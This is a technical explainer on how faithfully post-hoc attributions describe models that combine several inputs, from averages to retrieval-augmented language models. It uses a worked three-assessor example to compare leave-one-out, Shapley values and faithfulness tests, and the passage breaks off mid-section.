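# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations for models that combine several inputs

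## Models that combine several inputs and the explanations made of them afterwards

Many AI systems are *aggregators*, models or rules that turn several distinguishable inputs into one output. A hiring tool averages the scores of a panel, a diagnostic model turns hundreds of patches of a tissue image into one diagnosis, and a chatbot with web search writes one answer from ten pages. An *input* is one of the items combined, such as a score, a document, an image patch, a stream of sensor data or another model's report. The person who receives the output often cannot see how the inputs produced it, so researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which estimate afterwards how much each input contributed. An explanation may not match what the aggregator did, and even a correct one may not help a human supervisor notice that one of the inputs was biased from the start.

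### From averages to language models

The simplest aggregators are formulas. A mean adds the inputs up and divides by their number, so every input moves the output a little. A maximum returns the largest input, whatever the others are. A median puts the inputs in order and takes the middle one. For categories, the usual rule is a majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a protocol in which eleven language models each label the same 1,000 texts, and the label with the most votes wins. A weighted vote counts some votes more than others. The classic weighting, one of the rules tested in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), makes each voter's weight proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of questions the voter gets right. With natural logarithms, a voter that is right 90% of the time has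 a weight of about 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.4, so the better voter outvotes five of the weaker ones.

Ordinary machine-learning models also use votes like these. A random forest is a vote among many decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) point out in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that a person can follow a decision through a single tree but not through the whole collection. The voting rule is trivial in both cases, and the forest is hard to follow because of everything the rule combines.

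In all of these formulas somebody fixes the weights in advance. In attention-weighted pooling the model computes them afresh for each case. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a version for problems where a whole bag of items carries a single label, such as a tissue slide that a pathologist has marked only as malignant or benign. One neural network turns each patch $k$ of the slide into a list of numbers $h_k$. A second, small network gives each patch a raw score $s_k$. The model then computes

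$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}},$$

and a last step turns $z$ into the probability that the slide is malignant. The weights $a_k$ are positive and sum to one. If all the raw scores are equal, the formula is just the mean. If one raw score is far above the rest, the output depends on that patch and almost nothing else. The weights come free with the prediction and look very much like an explanation, and Ilse and colleagues suggested using them to point doctors to the regions that matter.

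The most flexible aggregator is a language model that takes in several texts and writes one. In retrieval-augmented generation, the texts are documents fetched by a search step. In systems with several models, they are the other models' answers. The aggregation rule is an instruction written in English. One, printed in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), describes the model as "an impartial aggregator", limits it to what the candidate answers state, and says it should omit or flag any disagreement it cannot settle. The instruction does not specify how much weight each candidate gets. In an experiment in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a language model acts as a conference's area chair. It receives all the reviews of a paper and must accept or reject it.

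A language model that merges several answers can write one that differs from all of them, whereas a vote can only return an answer already given. The model can also leave out content from the inputs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, had three models answer 100 research questions and then merged each set of answers. Of the requirements that exactly one of the three answers had met, the merged answer met 43.7% when a single call to a language model did the merging, and 51.1% when one call organised the material and another wrote it up. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes another form of loss, in which language models often write a diluted compromise when reviewers fundamentally disagree.

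A language-model summariser is less transparent than a majority vote, but there are still good reasons to choose one. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, the two methods did about equally well on a set of yes-or-no questions, but summarisers did better on competition mathematics and on a broad multiple-choice exam, where they could draw on the reasoning in the candidate responses as well as the final answers.

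Language models also differ from a mean in two ways that matter when explaining their output. The order of the inputs may change the output, and the model can add material from its training, so part of an answer may come from none of the inputs.

### Three assessors and one candidate

A small example makes it possible to check explanations by hand. Assessors A, B and C score a candidate out of ten. A gives 8, B gives 8 and C gives 2. Three different rules could combine the scores:

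| Rule | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (8 + 8 + 2) / 3 | 6 |
| Maximum | largest of 8, 8, 2 | 8 |
| Median | middle of 2, 8, 8 | 8 |

If a score is missing, the rule uses 5 instead. The example is useful even though nobody needs a mean explained, because the reader already knows exactly how each rule works and can check any explanation against it.

The 5 is a *reference value*, or baseline, which stands in for an input that a method treats as absent. Many explanation methods compare the actual output with what it would have been without a given input, but a rule that expects three numbers still needs a value in place of the missing one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues the stand-ins in use, including zeros, fixed default values, blurring for parts of an image, and averages over many values drawn from data.

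With language models, the stand-in for a missing input can be a sentence, and the choice of stand-in can change the result a good deal. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, measured how much an aggregator gained from seeing answers by two different models, using 100 questions that require combining several documents. Accuracy with two different answers was 9.3 percentage points higher than with one of the answers shown twice. It was 1.0 point higher than with one answer and a note that the other slot was empty, and 3.0 points lower than with no candidate answers, but neither of these two differences could be told apart from zero. These are averages over many questions, not explanations of a single output, but such explanations face the same difficulty, because an input's measured contribution depends on what it is compared with.

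### Explanations after the fact

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output produced after the model is trained, without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives linear regression as the simplest case, since its coefficients show how each input enters the prediction. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a far more ambitious attempt, Steerling-8B, a language model they trained so that its outputs can be traced to words in the prompt and to concepts people recognise. Training on texts with masked words also gave it a built-in representation of missing information, in effect a reference value it had already seen. They object that post-hoc tools are applied to models that were not trained to make those explanations valid.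 This is true of nearly every aggregator now in use, so the accuracy of post-hoc explanations needs testing case by case.

Most post-hoc methods for aggregators produce an *attribution*, a number for each input meant to show how much it contributed. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model did with its inputs. The person asking partly decides what counts as one input. A prompt is a string of word fragments, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) attributes to whole sentences, because a fragment has little meaning on its own. For a supervisor of several sources, the natural unit is usually the whole document or report.

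Removal methods remove an input or replace it with the reference value, and record how the output changes. Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods based on this principle. They include leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time, and several methods that use the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect on the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the aggregator, often only near one case, and its parameters serve as the explanation.

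Another family uses quantities from inside the model, such as attention weights like the $a_k$ above, or gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Language models can also generate citations to the documents behind a statement and written reports of which inputs they relied on, both of which are very easy to obtain. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected such self-reports by showing a model numbered documents and asking which one would matter most if removed.

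Limited access to a model narrows the choice of explanation methods. Rezaee and colleagues note that companies that sell a model through an online interface generally do not expose its gradients or attention weights. Removing inputs does not require this access, but it takes many queries, which becomes expensive when each output is a long text. Self-reports are also available without this access, but they come from the same process they are supposed to check.

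### What a supervisor sees

Suppose a manager receives the output 6 and knows that it is the mean of three scores. The scores might have been 6, 6 and 6, from a panel that agreed the candidate was middling, or 8, 8 and 2, in which case the manager would probably want to talk to assessor C before deciding anything. Aggregation discards the information the manager would need to tell these cases apart.

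With three numbers, the remedy is to show all three. This is less practical with ten long documents or several hundred image patches, and a list of inputs does not show which of them made a difference. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) reports that when several models and tools interact, it becomes hard to work out which model influenced the outcome or how the system settled a disagreement. Bandara and colleagues therefore keep every model's draft for later inspection. Wu and colleagues save the notes that pass between the two stages of their merging procedure, so that a reviewer can find where a detail dropped out. Both approaches need the builder's cooperation in advance, so a supervisor who has only a finished system has to fall back on post-hoc methods.

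The 2026 American midterm elections gave a public example. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a Washington Post test of chatbots' answers to questions about the election. ChatGPT cited an obscure website, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%. One man runs the site, which he designed to influence chatbots, and AI writes its content. A voter reading a fluent answer has little reason to suspect this. Two news researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), described voters receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". A citation gives the reader a page to check, but it does not establish how much of the answer came from that page.

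A bad source does not always affect a model's answer. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard using false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. So a supervisor who finds a dubious document among the inputs still doesn't know whether it affected the answer, which is what an attribution is meant to show.

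### Upstream bias and faults of the aggregator

*Upstream bias* is a systematic error already present in an input before the aggregator receives it. Suppose that assessors A and B each give a candidate 8, and that C's honest score would also be 8, but C takes six points off every candidate from this candidate's school. The mean is then 6 instead of 8, although the averaging rule worked as designed. Suppose instead that C's 2 is an honest judgement, but a programming error gives C's score two thirds of the total weight and splits the rest between A and B. The output is then 4 instead of 6. The candidate loses two points in both cases, but the first error is fixed by replacing the assessor and the second by correcting the formula. If the aggregator had used the maximum or the median, the output would have been 8 despite C's bias, and nobody could have detected the bias from the output alone.

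Automated reviewers can introduce upstream bias. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that language models rate scientific papers systematically higher than human reviewers do. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. The higher ratings are an error only if human ratings are roughly right. If they are, even one such reviewer on a panel inflates the mean rating, and the harm is greatest when only some papers get one.

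The choice of inputs can also introduce distortion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a question about a benefit scheme asked in Santali, an Indian language. The search step favours well-documented material in widely used languages, so the system answers from an English circular or not at all. The circular may be accurate, but the search left out other documents, and an attribution over the retrieved documents cannot include them.

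Faults of the aggregator are just as well documented. Naphade gave language models documents that all contradicted the answer each model initially favoured. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions when the documents were independent and on 69.8% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models tested showed the same pattern. Documents placed first had slightly more effect, and repetition had less effect when the model saw evidence for both sides. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which verbatim repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as a real preference among several sources. Even when no document contains an error, the model treats repetition of one source as agreement among several,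 which makes it easy to manipulate by publishing the same biased claim many times.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the two sources of distortion into one equation. They asked language models questions with two equally plausible answers, one associated with each of two groups, such as left and right in politics. They also controlled which side the document at each position in the prompt came from. The lean of the answers was approximately

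$$R \approx \sum_{p} w_p E_p,$$

where $E_p$ is the average lean of the documents at position $p$ and $w_p$ is the weight that the model in effect gives that position. Upstream bias would appear in the $E_p$ and a fault of the aggregator in the $w_p$. The fitted equation predicted the lean for new arrangements of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Some weights came out negative, meaning that a document leaning one way in that position pushed the answers slightly the other way. But to estimate the weights, the researchers had to know which way every document leaned and run the system on many questions. A supervisor with one answer in hand has neither advantage.

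## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model did with its inputs. To measure this, researchers must first turn the definition into a test. They have proposed many tests, and two of them can give opposite results for the same explanation.

### Plausibility, accuracy and truth about the world

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

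Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because raters who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

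In real measurements too, the explanation that better matches human judgment can be the less faithful one. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On film reviews, a model's attention weights agreed with the human markings better than the scores from LIME, a surrogate method, did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest cut the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, against 0.13 for the words with the most attention, so LIME's explanations were more faithful by this test.

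Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. When assessor C's bias against a school lowers the panel's mean, "C's score pulled the mean down" faithfully explains a wrong output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against grading explanations by human-marked correct answers, which reflect what the model should have done.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of an accurate model does not establish how the world works, even when both the model and the explanation are perfect. Researchers check the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and they check the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Suppose a hiring model predicts job performance very well, and a faithful explanation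 shows that it relies mostly on assessor A. A may be a good judge of ability, or may happen to interview the candidates with the best references. Deciding between these possibilities would require evidence from outside the model.

Oh and Jin still accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had argued more hopefully that even imperfectly faithful explanations can advance science if researchers check the ideas they get from them.

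### Three tests and the panel of assessors

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for explanations that simply name the inputs that mattered. Call the named inputs $R$. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for its output, usually the probability it gives to its answer. Let $f(x_R)$ be the score when only the named inputs remain, and $f(x_{\setminus R})$ the score when the named inputs are gone and the others remain. Then

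$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}).$$

A low sufficiency value is good because it means the named inputs nearly reproduce the output by themselves, while a high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the output falls without them. A negative comprehensiveness value means the model became more confident after the inputs named as important were removed. DeYoung and colleagues offered the two formulas as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

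The panel shows how they behave. Take the explanation "assessor A alone", let the panel's output play the part of the probability, and use 5 for any missing score:

| Rule | All three scores (8, 8, 2) | Only A kept (8, 5, 5) | A removed (5, 8, 2) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

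Under the maximum, the explanation gets the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, because B's 8 keeps the output at 8 when A's is replaced. The median reverses both results. A single 8 cannot keep the median at 8, and losing either 8 lowers it by 3, the largest possible drop with this reference value. Under the mean, sufficiency is perfect only by coincidence, because replacing B's 8 with 5 lowers the total by 3 and replacing C's 2 with 5 raises it by 3.

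For explanations that give each input a number, there is *infidelity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a list of changes to the inputs, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. The product $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall in output that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so a perfect explanation scores zero.

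The best explanation depends on which changes the tester makes. Under the maximum, replacing one score at a time with 5 never changes the output, so the best explanation gives all three assessors zero. Suppose the tester instead replaces A's score, B's score or both, with equal probability. Replacing both lowers the output by 3, and the all-zero explanation has an infidelity of 3. The best explanation now gives A and B a third of a point for each point taken off their scores. It predicts falls of 1, 1 and 2, while the actual falls are 0, 0 and 3, so its infidelity is 1.

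Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the inputs are changed. It is the gradient when inputs are changed slightly, one at a time, leave-one-out when whole inputs are removed one at a time, and the Shapley value when a certain mix of subsets is removed. A method's lowest infidelity score may therefore mostly reflect which changes the tester tried.

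### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict in this way by scoring three attributions for a model with four inputs and an output of 20. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the named inputs are the two with the highest attributions.

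| Attributions to inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each test because inputs 3 and 4 matter much more together than separately. Removing input 3 lowers the model's output by 2 points and removing input 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity, computed here by removing one input at a time, misses this joint effect and gives a perfect score to an attribution that ranks the pair last.

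According to Shanklin and colleagues, anyone who designs a faithfulness test makes three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which to run the model. The *assessment* is a rule for what counts as a favourable response to each alteration. The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison and counts a fall in the output as favourable. Infidelity uses many comparisons, counts a close match between predicted and actual changes as favourable, and takes the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

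They conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified relation between explanation and model. An explanation has to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a bare attribution leaves unclear what is being claimed. "Assessor A mattered" could mean that the output depended on A's score, or that A's score was enough to produce it. Only the second statement is true when the output is the maximum score, and only the first is true when it is the median. So the two tests don't contradict each other on the panel, because they test different statements.

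This seems right for the tests they examine, but those tests agree partly because their format allows only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on original and altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the computation inside the model disagrees more deeply, in a way that cannot be expressed in this format.

A second position is that faithfulness needs a separate definition for each task. Jacovi and Goldberg lean toward this view. They expect strict faithfulness to be a "unicorn" because any explanation simplifies, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or even for a given region of inputs.

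*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value. The first fills in missing inputs without regard to those that remain, while the second uses only values that fit with them. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues simulated applicants who changed their highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell far more when applicants followed the first version's rankings, because the second version spreads credit to inputs the model may not use. For a model of mortality, the second version credited body mass index, which the model never received. The second version was better, however, at identifying which 40 of 1,000 genes a simulated drug response depended on.

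The loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model and the biologist needs to know about the disease, so neither version suits both. But by Oh and Jin's distinction, the biologist's question is about the world, not faithfulness, so it is a poor argument for redefining faithfulness task by task. The loan case is more relevant to anyone supervising an aggregator.

### Reasons for denying credit

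American law gives these choices practical consequences. A lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant of the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, says these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

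Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant, uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between their risk scores among groups of factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of comparison profile is fairly easy. The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and is supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. Both are reasons to compare them with someone who barely qualified, and one of the regulator's example methods does this. The bank's researchers allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a much more favourable one.

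Factors that act together are harder to explain faithfully. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

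Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so both get zero, as A and B do under the maximum. The regulations prescribe no single method, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open which one to use.

### When a perfect score is uninformative

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, argue that faithfulness is sometimes a poor design goal. They study graph neural networks, which process linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule, by repeatedly merging messages from each item's neighbours. They call an explanation *strictly* faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. For networks whose merging step loses no information, they prove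 that the only strictly faithful explanation of an output about the whole graph is the graph itself. That explanation is useless because it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

Similarly, every assessor's score affects the panel's mean, so only "all three assessors" is strictly sufficient. Under the maximum and the median, "all three assessors" gets the best possible values, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 3. The more informative "A and B" gets the same values, so the tests don't penalise an explanation for including unnecessary assessors.

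Azzolin and colleagues found this weakness in an established measure for graphs. Explanations containing the top 30% of connections scored 18 out of 100, and those containing the top 90% scored 21. On their own measure, which deletes a fixed number of connections, the score fell from 54 to 34.

Faithfulness still matters despite their theorem, which applies only to the strict version. They note that one can settle for a smaller explanation that is faithful enough. The theorem also does not cover modular networks, in which one part selects a piece of the graph and a second part is supposed to use only that piece. The explanations from these networks still need checking, because Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that they can be entirely unrelated to how the networks reach their outputs.

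In the 2025 paper, choosing different altered graphs swapped the first- and second-ranked of three network designs on one benchmark. This matters to supervisors because a bank that reports a faithfulness score without saying how it altered the inputs could have chosen alterations that raise the score.

### Inputs unlike any in the training data

All of these tests run the model on inputs with something missing, and a model may behave strangely on inputs unlike those in its training data. Filling in the missing values at random can even produce impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which a person is recorded as both never married and a husband.

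Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier changes its answer to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Someone using a removal test would conclude that the irrelevant parts had mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

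Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of the objection is too weak. Critics say that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the altered input was unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because the tester replaced some inputs and the output changed. A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model.

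They then offer a stronger objection. Suppose a model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method replaces the word with a blank marker. The model never saw the marker in training, so its output for the marker depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. The explanation therefore partly reflects chance, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

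One approach is to add inputs with most of their words removed to the training data, which reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Only someone who controls the training can do this. Another approach is to remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important, retrain the model, and see whether it gets worse. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that this no longer tests the deployed model. It also notes that if the retrained model does just as well, the explanation may be wrong, or the remaining inputs may carry the same information. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead trains a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs. This avoids retraining for every explanation method, but it still tests a copy rather than the deployed model.

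Testers can also fill the gaps with realistic values, but this requires a second model to generate them, which testers must also check. It can also bring back the body mass index problem, where an unused input gets credit because it is correlated with a used one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that stays within regions where data exist. In its experiments, altering a model only where data were sparse drastically changed the ordinary attributions. The compromise was less sensitive to such changes than the ordinary attributions, and less biased by correlated inputs than fully realistic filling.

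Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes much less computation. Without changing the model, they fit a simple correction to its outputs so that its answers on masked inputs match its answers on complete ones more often. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often as well as methods that take more computation. However, the resulting attributions describe the model together with its correction, so a supervisor who wants to know about the deployed model has to assume that the two differ little.

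*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that researchers may deliberately use unusual inputs to study robustness, as long as they state that aim and do not present the result as an account of ordinary cases.

The objection that removing an input gives the model unusual data is probably weaker for aggregators whose inputs are whole items. A search step will sometimes return nine documents instead of ten, so a prompt with one document missing is ordinary. Attention-weighted pooling accepts any number of patches, so a tester can leave one out instead of blacking it out.

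*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that unnatural text can make a language model refuse to answer, and that a model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the text in front of it. If an explanation attributes an answer to a document and the answer stays the same without that document, the explanation scores poorly on comprehensiveness. But the model may have used the document when it was present and relied on memory once it was removed. Memory then has the same role as assessor B under the maximum, except that the tester cannot remove it to check.

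## Measuring an input's influence by removing it

Leave-one-out measures an input's effect when all the others are present, while the Shapley value also counts its effect when some of them are missing. The two methods agree when the model averages its inputs, but they can differ greatly when inputs repeat or depend on one another. In those cases, a supervisor who uses only one method may misjudge what would happen if a suspect input were removed.

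### Leave-one-out

Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present and the reference value replaces the rest. If $N$ is the set of all inputs, the leave-one-out attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

On the panel, assessors A and B gave 8, C gave 2, and a 5 replaces any missing score. The mean falls from 6 to 5 without A or without B, so each gets +1. It rises to 7 without C, so C gets −1. The maximum stays at 8 whichever score is removed, so all three assessors get 0. The median falls from 8 to 5 without A or without B, so each gets +3. It stays at 8 without C, so C gets 0.

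Each number correctly describes one removal, but together they divide the credit poorly. With no scores, the maximum and the median would both be 5, so there are 3 points to explain. The leave-one-out values add up to 0 under the maximum and 6 under the median. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a case in which two of three documents have the same good content and the third is useless. Leave-one-out gives all three a value of about zero, and anyone who then discards both good documents loses all the useful content.

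Removing one input at a time, known as leave-one-out, needs only one extra run per input. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Shapley value as a way of choosing which sentences to keep in a prompt, using the same learned scoring model for both. Leave-one-out could be faster and more accurate on the paper's benchmarks, because the Shapley value had to be estimated from a random sample of the orders in which sentences can be added, which introduces noise. But when a supporting sentence appeared twice, leave-one-out scored it as useless. Leave-one-out is a reasonable first choice if the supervisor has some way of knowing that the inputs don't overlap.

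### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. For an aggregator, the calculation starts with reference values only. The inputs then arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value is an input's average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

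where $n$ is the number of inputs and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs that arrive before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Three assessors can arrive in six orders. Assessor A's credit in each is:

| Order of arrival | A's credit, maximum | A's credit, median |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

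Under the maximum, A raises the output from 5 to 8 whenever it arrives before B. Under the median, the output rises to 8 only when both A and B are present, so A raises it only when it arrives after B. Averaged over all orders, A and B each get 1.5 in both cases, and C gets 0 because its score of 2 never changes either output. Under the mean, each score moves the output by a third of its distance from 5 in every order, so A and B each get +1 and C gets −1.

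Grouping the orders by which inputs came first gives an equivalent formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ arrives first, 1/6 for each case in which it arrives second, and 1/3 when it arrives last. Leave-one-out is the bracketed difference for the last case alone.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

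- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no inputs.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs that make the same difference to every set of other inputs get the same attribution.
- *Null player*: an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if an output is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency. Additivity is useful for anyone monitoring a system, because it lets them add up an input's attributions across a month of answers.

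The axioms determine how to divide the credit for a given $v$, but not how to define $v$. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, stress that the guarantees apply only after the analyst has decided what counts as an input and what happens when one is missing.

### How the reference value changes the answer

The 5 in the panel example was an arbitrary choice. Other values give different attributions for the same three scores and the same rules:

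| Value used for a missing score | Shapley values under the mean (A, B, C) | Shapley values under the maximum (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67, 2.67, 0.67 | 3.67, 3.67, 0.67 |
| 5 | 1, 1, −1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 8 | 0, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under the mean, C appears to have helped the candidate if a missing score counts as 0, but hurt them if it counts as 5 or 8. All three rows are faithful to the rule, but each compares the panel with a different alternative. If C's honest score would have been 8, the last row gives exactly the two points the candidate lost to C's bias. But a supervisor would already have to know the honest score to choose 8 for that reason.

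When analysts fill the gaps with draws from past cases, the attributions can also depend heavily on which cases they use, as Mohseni and colleagues show. They consider the version of the Shapley value that fills gaps only with values that fit the inputs still present, the one that gave credit to body mass index in a model that never received it. Suppose the output $g(u)$ depends only on an input $u$, and the model ignores a second input $r$. The ignored input nevertheless gets

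$$\phi_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[g(u)\mid r]-\mathbb{E}[g(u)]\big),$$

which is half of what knowing $r$ adds to the expected output. The sign can change with the data. Imagine a panel whose rule copies A's score and ignores C's. If C usually agreed with A last year, a 2 from C predicts a low score from A, and C gets negative credit. If C usually disagreed with A this year, the same 2 predicts a high score, and C gets positive credit. The rule and the candidate are the same in both calculations.

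Filling the gaps without regard to the other inputs avoids this, because an input the model ignores then always gets zero influence, but it brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. In Mohseni and colleagues' case, these are combinations of features that no real computer program would have.

### Redundancy and interaction

The maximum and the median have the same Shapley values for opposite reasons:

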